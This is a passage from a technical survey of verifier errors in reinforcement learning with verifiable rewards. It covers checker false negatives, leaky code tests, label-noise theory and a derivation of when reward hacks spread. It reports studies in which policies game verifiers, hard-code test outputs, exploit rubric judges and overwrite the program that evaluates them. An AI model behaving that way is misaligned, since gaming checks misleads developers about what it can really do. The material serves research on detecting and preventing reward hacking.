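If errors depended only on correctness, each of the two percentages would be about the same in every row. Here, when the reference answer is an interval, the verifier compares only the text before the first comma. If the reference answer is (3, ∞), it rejects the correct response "x > 3" and accepts the wrong response "(3, 5)".

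This problem barely affects the pooled J of 0.90 because intervals are only 4% of the sample. Accurate verdicts on other prompts don't compensate for it, just as they don't compensate for wrong reference answers.

Small strata need more grading. With 20 correct and 20 incorrect responses, the standard error of J is about 0.14, so the interval row clearly differs from the others, but its true J could still be slightly positive. Grading 200 of each would reduce the standard error to about 0.04. Similar rates in every row wouldn't prove that the errors are random, because the rates might vary with a property that nobody examined.

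The consequences also depend on whether the property belongs to the prompt or to the response. A policy can change how it writes its own answer but not the form of the reference answer. If the grader had sorted by the form of the response, such a change would move responses from one row to another.

### Correct answers in unexpected formats

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on responses from one strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. GPT-4o labelled whether each response matched the reference answer, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. The table gives the false negative rate, ρ⁻, on four mathematics datasets and on WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance.

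| Dataset | VERL checker | Qwen-Math checker | Hugging Face checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| ORZ-Math | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| DeepscaleR | 14% | 6% | 6% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 22% | 14% | 12% |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 65% | 42% | 53% |

All the responses come from the same model, so the differences between rows reflect the problems and the answers they require. The differences between columns partly reflect how the checkers work. The VERL checker mainly matches strings, while the other two can interpret mathematical notation. Even these two better checkers can miss equivalent answers. Huang and colleagues give examples in which rule-based checking fails to match π/4 with 45°, or the binomial coefficient "n choose 4" with n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24.

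Wrong acceptances were rare, with a hacked share of at most 2% on every dataset. The hacked share is the fraction of accepted responses that are incorrect, so it can differ from ρ⁺, the rate at which the checker accepts incorrect responses. If 80% of responses are correct, a checker with a ρ⁻ of 12% and a hacked share of 1% accepts about 3.6% of the incorrect ones.

Huang and colleagues also found that false negatives become more common as the model writing the responses gets stronger. They explain that strong models solve complex problems whose answers the rules can't handle. This can happen even if the checker stays the same. Suppose the checker rejects 2% of correct simple answers and 30% of correct complex ones. If 5% of a weak model's correct answers are complex, ρ⁻ is 3.4%. If that share is 20% for a stronger model, ρ⁻ rises to 7.6%.

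In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of false negatives in a much larger dataset. They generated four responses to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems and used two language models to recheck the 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected. Both models judged 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, to be correct. In a manual review of 200 of those 87,000, only one was wrong.

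This share of rejections is the 38% that Cai and colleagues cite. If the checker accepted all of the remaining responses, about 774,000, and all of them were correct, ρ⁻ is roughly 87/(87 + 774), or about 10%. This is similar to what Huang and colleagues found on mathematics.

The most common cause of these errors was natural language in the response or the reference answer, followed by formatting and then by differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality. The errors also varied by source. More than half of the rejected responses to problems from one Chinese school collection were correct.

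A checker's errors also depend on its settings. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that rewrote reference answers without changing their mathematical value. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites. The audit also found a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more. Its false positives depend on the size of the reference answer, as they would with a relative tolerance of 0.01%.

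Language models that act as judges make a different kind of feature-dependent error. Their false positives are concentrated in responses with certain surface features, such as a stray symbol, meaningless text or a confident opening.

### Harder problems and later training steps

Error rates can vary greatly with problem difficulty. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements of a verifier that works without a reference answer. It rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% in the easiest. J would therefore be negative in the hardest quarter if the verifier accepted more than 51% of incorrect responses, but in the easiest quarter only if it accepted more than 99.4%.

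For rule-based checkers, the effect of difficulty is hard to separate from the effect of answer format. Skywork-OR1 contains hard problems, but their answers may also be more complicated to write. Separating the two effects would require comparing easy and hard problems whose answers have the same form.

Xu and colleagues also tracked false negatives during training. They trained two Qwen models on 5,000 problems, sampled eight responses to each problem per pass, and rechecked the verdicts with the same pair of language models. On average, false negatives made up as much as 20% of all responses, and their share of correct responses, ρ⁻, was even higher. This is well above the rough estimate of 10% for the full dataset. One reason may be that Xu and colleagues chose problems with low pass rates, which favours problems where checkers reject correct answers.

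By the end of training, about half of the problems had at least one false negative. Xu and colleagues attribute the rise to the policies trying more varied formats. But this count is cumulative, so its rise doesn't show that the error rate increased.

Early in training, the checker found no correct responses for 50% of the prompts, while the language models found none for only 35%. So on 15% of prompts, the policy had solved the problem at least once but received no reward for it. This gap narrowed later in training. Random errors would rarely hide every correct response in a group that contained several. If each correct response had an independent 20% chance of rejection, the checker would reject all three correct responses in a group only 0.8% of the time. A group with no accepted responses gives the policy nothing to learn from, but it doesn't push the policy towards wrong answers.

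### Errors that cluster within a group

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured how often errors occur together. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct wrote eight responses to each of 24,998 mathematics problems. The correlation between verifier errors on responses to the same prompt was 0.53, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.56. For estimating the average error rate, eight such responses are worth only

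8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7

independent ones.

Some correlation would appear even if the errors were random, because some problems are harder than others. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability s, the chance of a verifier error on each response is

e = ρ⁻ · s + ρ⁺ · (1 − s).

The correlation within groups is the variance of e across prompts divided by ē(1 − ē), where ē is the average of e. If the error rates are constant, e always lies between ρ⁻ and ρ⁺, so the correlation can't exceed the larger of the two. A correlation of 0.53 would then require an error rate of at least 53%, far above what Huang and colleagues measured on mathematics problems. The error rates must therefore vary between prompts, unless one of them is that high.

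Errors on the same prompt can be correlated simply because the verifier errs more often on some prompts than on others. If the chance of an error is 5% on half of the prompts and 75% on the other half, the correlation between errors on the same prompt is 0.51, even if they are otherwise independent. Xin doesn't try to separate the effects of shared difficulty and shared answer format. It is also somewhat uncertain which verdicts were errors. Human annotators labelled only 5,556 of the 199,984 responses, so the estimate must rest mostly on automatic judgments of correctness.

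| Form of the answer | Correlation of errors within a group |
|---|---|
| Number with a unit in text | about 0 |
| Answer with trailing whitespace | 0.09 |
| Small number | 0.38 |
| Fraction | 0.47 |
| Interval or tuple | 0.66 |
| Square root | 0.69 |

A plausible explanation for this pattern is that a policy adds a unit or a trailing space to only some of its responses, whereas the problem largely determines whether the answer is a fraction or an interval. If so, the policy could learn to write its answers in a way that avoids the errors from units and trailing spaces, but it would have much less control over those from fractions and intervals.

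The correlation doesn't show how much these errors affect training. Xin recalculated the advantages under four configurations of a rule-based checker, ranging from exact string matching to one that handles fractions and percentages. Between any two configurations, at most 0.83% of groups contained a response whose advantage changed sign. Checkers of this kind can therefore disagree about a large share of deliberately rewritten answers and still agree on nearly everything a small model writes. Their agreement doesn't prove that they are right, because they could all make the same mistake.

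### Training with leaky tests

Programming tests tend to make the opposite error and accept incorrect programs, because a few tests rarely catch every bug. Zhang measured how natural errors of this kind affect training. MBPP, a set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated ones. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 of the problems, rewarding programs that passed the original "leaky" tests in one set of runs and the additional "hardened" tests in the other. The two sets were otherwise the same, each with five random seeds, 400 training steps, groups of eight and no KL penalty.

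In the preregistered main comparison, Zhang examined whether training with the hardened tests would give an advantage of at least 1.5 percentage points on 292 held-out problems, scored with the additional tests. The measured advantage was only 0.20 points, with a 90% interval of −0.42 to 0.74. The runs with leaky tests received 8.37 points more reward during training, but most of that extra reward evidently did not reflect greater skill.

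The margin of 1.5 points is wide compared with the gains from such short training. Both sets of runs improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP problems and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on the other held-out benchmark, HumanEval+. Zhang puts the upper limit of the advantage at 0.75 points, roughly a third of the average improvement. The experiment therefore rules out a large loss from the leaky tests, but not a smaller one that would still matter to someone trying to get the most out of training.

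#### Finding the leaks before training

Before training the model, Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from it and ran both sets of tests on them. A problem's leakiness is the share of programs passing the original tests that fail the additional ones. If the additional tests are right, this is the problem's hacked share.

This audit predicted well where false positives would occur during training. Across 216 problems, the rank correlation between leakiness and the later share of false positives among accepted programs was 0.80, and it barely changed after Zhang controlled for difficulty. On the 77 problems the audit classed as leaky, 45.9% of accepted programs failed the additional tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. The errors therefore depend strongly on the prompt, and a pooled rate hides most of the variation. Zhang estimates that repairing the tests of 18 problems would remove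 about half of the false positives.

A sample of 16 programs misses some leaks, because a weak model may pass the tests on a hard problem only once or twice. Programs written during training exposed leaks in 74 problems where the audit had found none.

Zhang repeated the experiment with two other models and found similar patterns.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
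| Rank correlation of leakiness with later false positives | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Share of false positives on leaky problems minus share on the others | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| False positives with genuinely wrong code | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |

The last row shows that failing the additional tests does not prove that code has a bug. Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs and confirmed that the code was wrong in 47.6% of them, with a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5%. In most of the rest, the additional tests were faulty or the task was ambiguous. For example, one task is to find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The correct answer for "Aaa" is 1, but the additional tests accept only 0 because their expected outputs come from a reference program with a bug. As Zhang found more faults like this, the estimated share of wrong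 code fell from 68.8% to 47.6%.

The hardened tests are an imperfect verifier too, because they produce false negatives. This makes the main comparison less clear-cut, since both verifiers make errors.

#### Why the leaks did little damage

A test suite that accepts every correct program has ρ⁻ = 0, so J is 1 − ρ⁺ on every problem. However many bugs the tests miss, J can fall to zero but not below it, so a wrong program can receive as much reward as a correct one but never more. In the invented example with intervals, J was negative because the verifier also rejected most correct answers.

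The leaks still reinforce some wrong programs. In 11.9% of the Qwen groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive. But hardened tests would often have rejected these programs without leaving a correct one to reward. On problems where every accepted program in the audit had been a false positive, only 14.9% of the groups with mixed verdicts contained a program that passed both sets of tests, compared with 98.8% on problems with no measured leak.

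The wrong programs also shared little that a policy could reuse on other problems. On the problem with the most persistent false positives, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different. The untrained models already made most of the characteristic mistakes, and the leaky tests accepted them. Zhang concludes that training selected existing errors and did not teach the policy to exploit the tests. New 800-step runs with the DeepSeek and Llama models showed no growth in the share of groups where only false positives were rewarded, although a modest rise could have gone unnoticed in the Llama runs.

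The average result could still hide damage to particular kinds of problems. On the 47 held-out MBPP problems with measured leaks, training with the hardened tests gave an advantage of 1.60 points, compared with almost none on the other 81. But Zhang chose this comparison after seeing the data, and five problems account for 60% of the difference. In the DeepSeek runs, the advantage on leaky problems was reversed.

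Real verifier errors therefore don't fit the random channel, but a policy won't necessarily exploit them. Zhang's false positives were persistent and highly predictable, yet each earned a reward on only one problem, unlike a planted trigger word that earns one on every problem. The experiment covers only small models and short programs, so larger models or longer tasks could still reveal a weakness that many test suites share.

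## Whether the policy learns the task before it learns the false positives

A trigger that works on every problem can spread, unlike the errors in Zhang's leaky tests, but the policy may learn the task first. If the policy already solves most prompts when it discovers the trigger, the trigger can add little reward. Researchers have often seen a similar order in supervised learning, where neural networks learn the correctly labelled examples first and memorise the wrong labels later.

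### Networks that fit the correct labels first

Arpit and colleagues proposed this order in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017). According to *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks* (Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin, 2023), their evidence was that validation accuracy peaked before the networks fitted their training data well.

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, show the two phases directly. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after flipping 40% of the labels at random. At first the network predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled photographs, but later it learned to repeat the wrong labels. They also prove that a linear classifier with somewhat fewer features than examples goes through the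 same phases on two overlapping clusters of points, so the order doesn't require a deep network.

Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin explain it by cancellation. Suppose a network learns to tell handwritten 7s from 9s, and a share ρ of the labels are wrong. An untrained network gives both labels a probability of about 0.5 for every image, so each image pushes the parameters equally hard towards its own label. A mislabelled 7 looks like the other 7s, so it pushes in almost exactly the opposite direction to the correctly labelled ones. The sum of the pushes has the same direction as with clean labels, but is (1 − ρ) − ρ = 1 − 2ρ times as large. Symmetric noise shrinks everything else in the theory by the same factor.

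The balance shifts as the network learns. If it gives each 7 a probability f of being a 7, each correctly labelled 7 pushes with strength 1 − f and each mislabelled one with strength f. At a noise rate of ρ, the two groups cancel when (1 − ρ)(1 − f) = ρf, so f = 1 − ρ. With 40% noise, f is then 0.6, the share of 7s labelled correctly. After that, the network can lower its training loss only by treating individual images differently, which means memorising them. In an experiment with 40% noise, the ratio of the two groups' pushes fell from about 1.5 to about 1 by the time the test error was lowest. Until then, the network got steadily worse at reproducing the wrong labels.

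### A task where the wrong labels come first

Liu and Lu (2026, *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*) found the opposite order. They trained two-layer networks to add whole numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7, and replaced some of the training answers with random wrong ones. Accuracy on the wrong answers rose before accuracy on the right ones with all four optimisers they tried. The difference in speed was not large, but it was consistent and was greater when fewer answers were wrong.

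Cancellation needs similar examples, which this task probably lacks. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, and two different sums with the same answer, such as 3 + 4 and 2 + 5, never have the same symbol in the same position. Right answers to other sums therefore do little at first to counteract a wrong one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and Lu saw the same order early in training on handwritten digits, where images of the same digit look alike. They note that they used the whole training set in every update, and that each wrong label can then receive a stronger training signal than each right one. The order seems to depend on the training method as well as the data.

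Fitting the wrong labels first didn't stop the networks from learning to add. Even when 80% of the training answers were wrong, Liu and Lu could recover nearly perfect accuracy on new sums by keeping only the strongest periodic pattern in each neuron's weights. The network had learned the rule, but its memorised answers hid this. Something similar may happen in a policy that exploits a verifier. Egashira and colleagues' "Certainly" model, for example, could solve nearly all of its problems given 16 attempts.

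### Scattered errors and shared errors

Cancellation also requires the errors to have nothing in common. Suppose 40 of 100 legitimate emails are labelled "spam", and a linear classifier has one weight for what all legitimate emails share and a separate weight for each email's peculiarities. At the start, each email pushes both of its weights one unit towards its label. The shared weight gets 60 pushes towards "legitimate" and 40 towards "spam", a net push of 20 in the right direction. A mislabelled email's individual weight gets one push towards "spam". The email's score therefore moves 20 − 1 = 19 units towards "legitimate", so the classifier initially classifies it correctly despite the wrong label.

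Now suppose that the 40 mislabelled emails are the ones with a digital signature, and that the signature has its own weight. All 40 emails push that weight towards "spam", so the score of a signed email moves 20 − 40 = −20 units and the classifier learns the error from the first update. If only 10 emails were mislabelled, the score of a signed email would at first move in the right direction, by 80 − 10 = 70 units. But the signature's weight would grow ten times as fast as the individual weights the classifier needs to memorise scattered errors.

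The proofs of early learning rule this out by assumption. *A Theoretical Analysis of Learning with Noisily Labeled Data* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2021), for instance, assumes that a corrupted label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the example looks like. During the first pass over the data, before any example repeats, such labels only pull the scores towards zero. If the corrupted labels depended on a signature, they would pull the scores of signed emails towards one label. A policy that trains only on new prompts is always in its first pass, so it is protected against memorising a misprint in an answer key, but it can still learn a trigger phrase.

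In RLVR, a false positive affects training only when the policy produces it, as with active wrong keys. A rare false positive therefore has little effect at first, but its effect grows as the policy produces it more often.

### An equation for the hacked share

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive a condition for this spread. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response and that training follows the exact gradient of the average verifier reward, without GRPO's normalisation. Let s be the share of responses that are correct and h the share that are incorrect but accepted, which they call hacks. The acceptance rate is then q = s + h, and the hacked share of accepted responses is w = h/q.

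Since w rises whenever h/s does, we can track log(h/s) instead. Let g_c, g_h and g_r be the gradients of the logarithms of the correct, hacked and rejected shares. A small step along each gradient makes that kind of response more likely. Training moves the parameters along ∇q, the gradient of q, so log(h/s) changes at the rate (g_h − g_c) · ∇q.

The gradient ∇q can be written in two ways. Because q = s + h, it equals s · g_c + h · g_h. Because the rejected share is 1 − q, it also equals −(1 − q) · g_r. Multiplying the first expression by 1 − q and the second by q, and adding them, gives

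∇q = q(1 − q) · [g_c − g_r + w · (g_h − g_c)].

Substituting this into the rate of change gives the equation for the hacked share:

d log(h/s)/dt = q(1 − q) · [(g_h − g_c) · (g_c − g_r) + w · |g_h − g_c|²].

Moya and colleagues call the first term in the brackets correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if a change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks (responses that fool the verifier) over correct ones. Suppose a policy often runs out of space before it gives an answer. Learning to be brief turns some rejected responses into correct ones, but if hacks are especially short, brevity favours them even more. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It grows with w because hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of the accepted responses.

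Accuracy can rise at first even as the hacked share grows, because accuracy is s = q(1 − w) and acceptance q may grow fast enough to offset the growth in the hacked share w. Moya and colleagues simulated a small policy whose parameters affect many prompts at once. With an initial hacked share of 10%, both accuracy and verifier reward improved. With 50%, accuracy fell throughout. With 30%, accuracy first improved and then declined, while acceptance kept growing. The hacked share grew from the start of that run, although the rise and fall in accuracy makes it look as if the policy learned the task first and the false positives later.

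#### One prompt with separate logits

The simplest case is a single prompt with one correct, one hacked and one rejected response. Each response has its own logit, an adjustable number that the policy converts into a probability. Increasing h/s means raising the hacked response's logit and lowering the correct one's. If we list the logits in the order correct, hacked, rejected, then g_h − g_c = (−1, 1, 0) and g_c − g_r = (1, 0, −1). The dot product of these vectors, the leakage, is −1, and the squared length of g_h − g_c is 2, so the expression in brackets is 2w − 1.

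The hacked share of accepted responses, w, grows only if it is already above one half. If 20% of responses are correct and 1% are hacks, w is 1/21, or about 5%, and training lowers it. On a single prompt, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how fast w moves but not its direction. As in the bandit model, the more common kind of accepted response displaces the other, so in this example the policy learns the task first.

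#### One trigger on many prompts

A trigger phrase can earn a reward on every prompt, so training on one prompt makes the phrase more likely on the others. Extending the same calculation to N prompts shows how much this matters. Each prompt starts with 20% correct responses, 1% hacks and 79% rejected responses. Each has its own logit for the correct answer, but a single logit controls the trigger on all of them.

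If we sum the rewards over all prompts, the gradient for the correct logit on one prompt is s(1 − q) = 0.20 × 0.79 = 0.158. Each prompt also contributes h(1 − q) = 0.01 × 0.79 = 0.0079 to the gradient for the trigger's logit, so N prompts contribute 0.0079N. The trigger's logit grows faster than the correct logits when 0.0079N exceeds 0.158, that is, when N is greater than s/h = 20.

| Prompts that share the trigger | Push on each correct answer | Push on the trigger | Hacked share above which the trigger gains |
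|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.158 | 0.008 | 50% |
| 20 | 0.158 | 0.158 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 0.158 | 0.79 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.158 | 7.9 | 0.1% |

In the equation for the hacked share, the leakage shrinks from −1 to −1/N, and the squared length of g_h − g_c is 1 + 1/N. So the hacked share grows if it is above 1/(N + 1), which gives the last column. With a thousand prompts, a trigger that appears in one in 500 accepted responses spreads faster than the correct answers.

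The example understates how fast the policy learns the task, because correct answers to different problems usually have something in common too. If one logit controls the correct answers on all N prompts, its gradient is N × 0.158, which is 20 times the trigger's for any N. The threshold for the hacked share then goes back to one half.

Real skills lie somewhere in between. A technique that helps on M prompts gains faster than a trigger that works on N prompts as long as M · s is greater than N · h, so the number of prompts a hack works on matters as much as how often it occurs. With 1,000 prompts and the same starting shares, a technique that helps on 100 of them stays ahead of the trigger, while one that helps on only 10 falls behind.

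Moya and colleagues also tested a hack that works on every prompt. A small language model had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying it earned full reward. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected responses, and then ran 20 rounds of GRPO. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% of all responses were correct. The rules also apply to every prompt, so learning to follow them was as widely useful as copying. The model may have come to favor copying because it is easier to do without a mistake.

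#### Prompts that the policy cannot solve

The calculation so far treats all prompts alike, but training reinforces a trigger more strongly on prompts the policy can't solve. Suppose the trigger appears in 1% of the responses to each of two prompts, one that the policy solves 20% of the time and one that it never solves. In a large GRPO group, the solvable prompt pushes up the trigger's logit by 0.01 × 0.79/0.41 ≈ 0.02, and the unsolvable one pushes it up by 0.01 × 0.99/0.10 ≈ 0.10. The second push is five times as strong because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is smaller when few responses are rewarded.

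Once the policy has mastered a prompt, nearly all responses to it earn the same reward, so the prompt contributes almost nothing to the policy update. The unsolved prompts keep raising the trigger's probability after the skill has stopped improving. Because the trigger's logit is shared across prompts, the trigger also becomes more likely on the solved prompts, where it earns as much as a correct answer and training does little to suppress it. In this model, a policy can therefore learn most of the task first and still lose it later.

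### When exploitation began in training runs

Many runs show real improvement before exploitation takes over, but the length of this period varies. Gupta and Joshi report timings for three different designs. Huang and colleagues, who also measured the errors of rule-based checkers, trained a policy against a language model they had fine-tuned as a verifier. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used logic tasks in which the model should infer a general rule from labelled examples. The checker tests only whether the response labels the examples correctly, so a model can pass by listing the labels without finding a rule. Li trained policies on mathematics against a judge that only accepts or rejects.

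A fourth experiment uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each prompt. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. For each response, a language model marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

| Experiment | How the policy earned undeserved reward | Timing |
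|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Fooled a fine-tuned language model | Reward and true performance part near step 450 |
| Helff and colleagues | Listed labels instead of stating a rule | True reward falls behind from about step 250 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, weak verifier | Met medical criteria only in part or by implication | Score on an outside benchmark peaks at step 200 |
| Li | Mostly gave empty outputs | Locked in within about 170 steps, in 5 of 10 seeds |

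These step counts are not directly comparable, because the runs differ in batch size, learning rate and model, and the researchers measured different events. Still, the pattern is plausible. A model can list labels on any logic task, however hard the rule is to find, whereas fooling a fine-tuned verifier may require patterns that a policy rarely produces at first. Li also found that the same design may or may not lead to collapse, depending on the random seed.

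#### A rebound after failed attempts

Hacking can decline early in training and then return. Gupta and Joshi describe such a rebound in the experiments of Wu and Tang (*From Rebound to Remedy*, 2026), where the policy could overwrite the program that evaluated it. The policy's early attempts to do this failed and became less common, but later attempts succeeded. In the end, 99.9% of the responses of one model, Phi-4-mini, were hacks, and only 1.2% of its first attempts at the task were correct.

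The hacked-share equation helps explain this, because only successful attempts count towards h. Training suppresses a failed attempt like any other rejected response. Once an attempt succeeds, the reward favours the same method on every prompt where it works. The number of attempts is therefore a poor guide to how strongly training would reinforce a successful one.

#### Undeserved credit from the start

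The rubric experiment doesn't fit a strict division into two phases. Mahmoud and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini, a weak verifier, with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they had three stronger models judge the criteria that the training verifier had newly credited since the last check. A new credit counted as wrong if all three rejected it.

| Training verifier and subject | Wrong share of new credits |
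|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | Rises from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, a large part of the apparent progress was false from the first check, so the policy was learning the task and the verifier's errors at the same time. The verifier often made the same kinds of error, such as giving credit for a criterion with two requirements when the response met only one. The mix of these errors hardly changed during training and was similar for both verifiers. The policy seems to have triggered the same kinds of error more often, without finding new ones.

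The rising percentages may overstate how much exploitation sped up. When genuine progress slows, fewer new credits are deserved, so the share that is wrong rises even if the number of wrong credits stays constant. But scores on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, also suggest a real loss. Under the weak verifier, the medical policy's score reached 0.293 at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the strong verifier, the policy was still improving at the final check, when it scored 0.316. Larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in wrong credits under the weak verifier, so greater skill at the start did not prevent it.

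### What the initial hacking rate leaves out

If the trigger's initial frequency determined its spread, a designer could measure that frequency before training and predict when the trigger would start to spread. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tested this on LeetCode programming problems, using 325 training runs with two Qwen3 models and two deliberate loopholes. In one, the prompt mentions a test function but doesn't show it, and the policy can earn full reward by writing an easy version of that function. In the other, a program earns full reward if it passes the examples in the prompt, so the policy can hard-code their answers.

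They define the onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses are hacks. A policy with a higher initial hacking rate sometimes took much longer to reach the onset than one with a lower rate. The same initial policy also reached the onset at very different times when they changed the learning rate, the order of the prompts or the number of responses per prompt.

Sampling more responses per prompt tended to bring the onset forward. Deng and colleagues suggest that a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack, which training can then reinforce. If a hack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each response, a step with 16 prompts and 16 responses per prompt has a 2.5% chance of including it. With 64 responses per prompt, the chance is almost 10%, and the median wait for the first example falls from about 27 steps to about 7. The hacked-share equation leaves out this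 randomness because it follows the average gradient, to which even the rarest hack contributes from the start.

The onset also varies by chance between runs of the same design. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight designs ten times with the larger model and used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five. The prediction was off by 24% on average. The onset in a single run is therefore a poor guide to which verifier is safer.

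Their simulator, SimHack, did better, with an average error of 11%. For each prompt it tracks the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and anything else, without modeling the network's parameters. It learns from a few reference runs how a reward on one prompt changes these probabilities on all the others. After Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, it ranked the eight designs for the larger model almost in the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.85. This supports the idea that effects across prompts matter, but it doesn't show that they arise from anything as simple as a shared logit.

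The hard-coding loophole gives more direct support. Before training, many responses that passed only the examples contained ordinary mistakes, and clear hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding came to dominate. Copying expected outputs works on any problem that shows them, whereas an ordinary mistake that happens to pass the examples is tied to one problem, like the errors in Zhang's leaky tests. The simulator also identified the prompts where rewarding a hack most encouraged hacking elsewhere. The most influential responses took shortcuts or listed special cases instead of solving the problem.

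The order of the prompts had a large effect too. Starting with the easiest prompts led to an earlier onset of hacking than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest this happens because the hard prompts are then grouped late in training, when few correct responses compete with the hacks. This agrees with the calculation for unsolvable prompts. Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four other orders of the same prompts. In real runs, these delayed the onset by 97% on average compared with four simple orders. Before the onset, policies trained on the chosen orders were slightly better at solving problems without hacking, so the delay did not come from slower learning.

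The onset measures the policy's behaviour rather than its accuracy. In the runs where the policy could write its own tests, a response counted as a hack if those tests were too lenient, even when its program was correct. A policy past the onset might therefore still solve some of the problems it appears to cheat on. Both loopholes were also deliberate and easy to reuse, so the timings don't indicate how soon a policy would start exploiting an ordinary test suite.

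### When skill comes first

A policy is likely to learn the task first if correct answers have more in common across prompts than false positives do, or if false positives have more in common but are rare enough to offset this. Leaky test suites seem to meet this condition. It fails when one trick works on most prompts while each correct answer needs its own method, and also when the trick is common from the start, as approximate answers were for Egashira and colleagues' models.

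Learning the task first doesn't guarantee that the policy keeps solving it, because the reward doesn't favour correct responses over hacks. The policy is safest if it solves every training prompt before it finds the trigger, because all responses then earn the same reward and the updates stop. But designers usually avoid prompts that the policy always solves, since it can't learn anything from them. Deng and colleagues, for example, used only medium and hard problems. Prompts that the policy often fails give it more to learn, but they also leave more cases where a trigger can earn a reward that the policy can't earn by solving the problem.

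## Whether remedies for label noise work on verifier rewards

A supervised learner that knows both error rates can undo class-conditional noise on average. El Mansouri and colleagues take the method from Natarajan and colleagues (2013), who turned any loss on noisy labels into an unbiased estimate of the loss on the true ones. Let f(1) and f(0) be the losses of a given prediction when the label is 1 or 0. The learner replaces them with

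f̂(1) = [(1 − ρ⁺) · f(1) − ρ⁻ · f(0)] / J,
f̂(0) = [(1 − ρ⁻) · f(0) − ρ⁺ · f(1)] / J.

If the true label is 1, the learner sees a 1 with probability 1 − ρ⁻ and a 0 with probability ρ⁻, and the average of the two corrected losses, weighted by these probabilities, is f(1). Likewise, the average is f(0) if the true label is 0. With enough data, the correction fixes both the shifted threshold that misclassified the newsletter and the distorted logistic loss in Long and Servedio's example.

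### The correction applied to rewards

Wang, Liu and Li (2020) used the same idea to correct rewards in Q-learning, an older form of reinforcement learning, and Cai and colleagues apply it to RLVR. For a pass/fail reward, f(1) = 1 and f(0) = 0, so the formula becomes

r̂ = (r̃ − ρ⁺) / J.

Cai and colleagues call this the backward correction. With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.3, J is 0.6, so an accepted response gets a reward of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.6 ≈ −0.17. The average reward is then 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1 for a correct response and 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0 for an incorrect one.

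The corrected rewards become more extreme as J shrinks. The table uses equal error rates, so the variance is the same for correct and incorrect responses.

| Both error rates | J | Reward if accepted | Reward if rejected | Variance for a given response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.14 |
| 0.30 | 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.31 |
| 0.40 | 0.2 | 3.00 | −2.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 5.50 | −4.50 | 24.75 |

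The variance of the corrected reward is ρ(1 − ρ)/J², which grows without limit as J approaches zero. The correction also multiplies the average difference in reward between correct and incorrect responses by 1/J, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same, and the corrected rewards contain no more information than the original verdicts.

In classification, the correction changes which classifier looks best. In reinforcement learning, the most accurate policy already has the highest expected reward when verifier errors are random and J > 0. The correction can therefore only affect how training reaches that policy, or the balance between the reward and a KL penalty.

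### What group normalisation leaves of the correction

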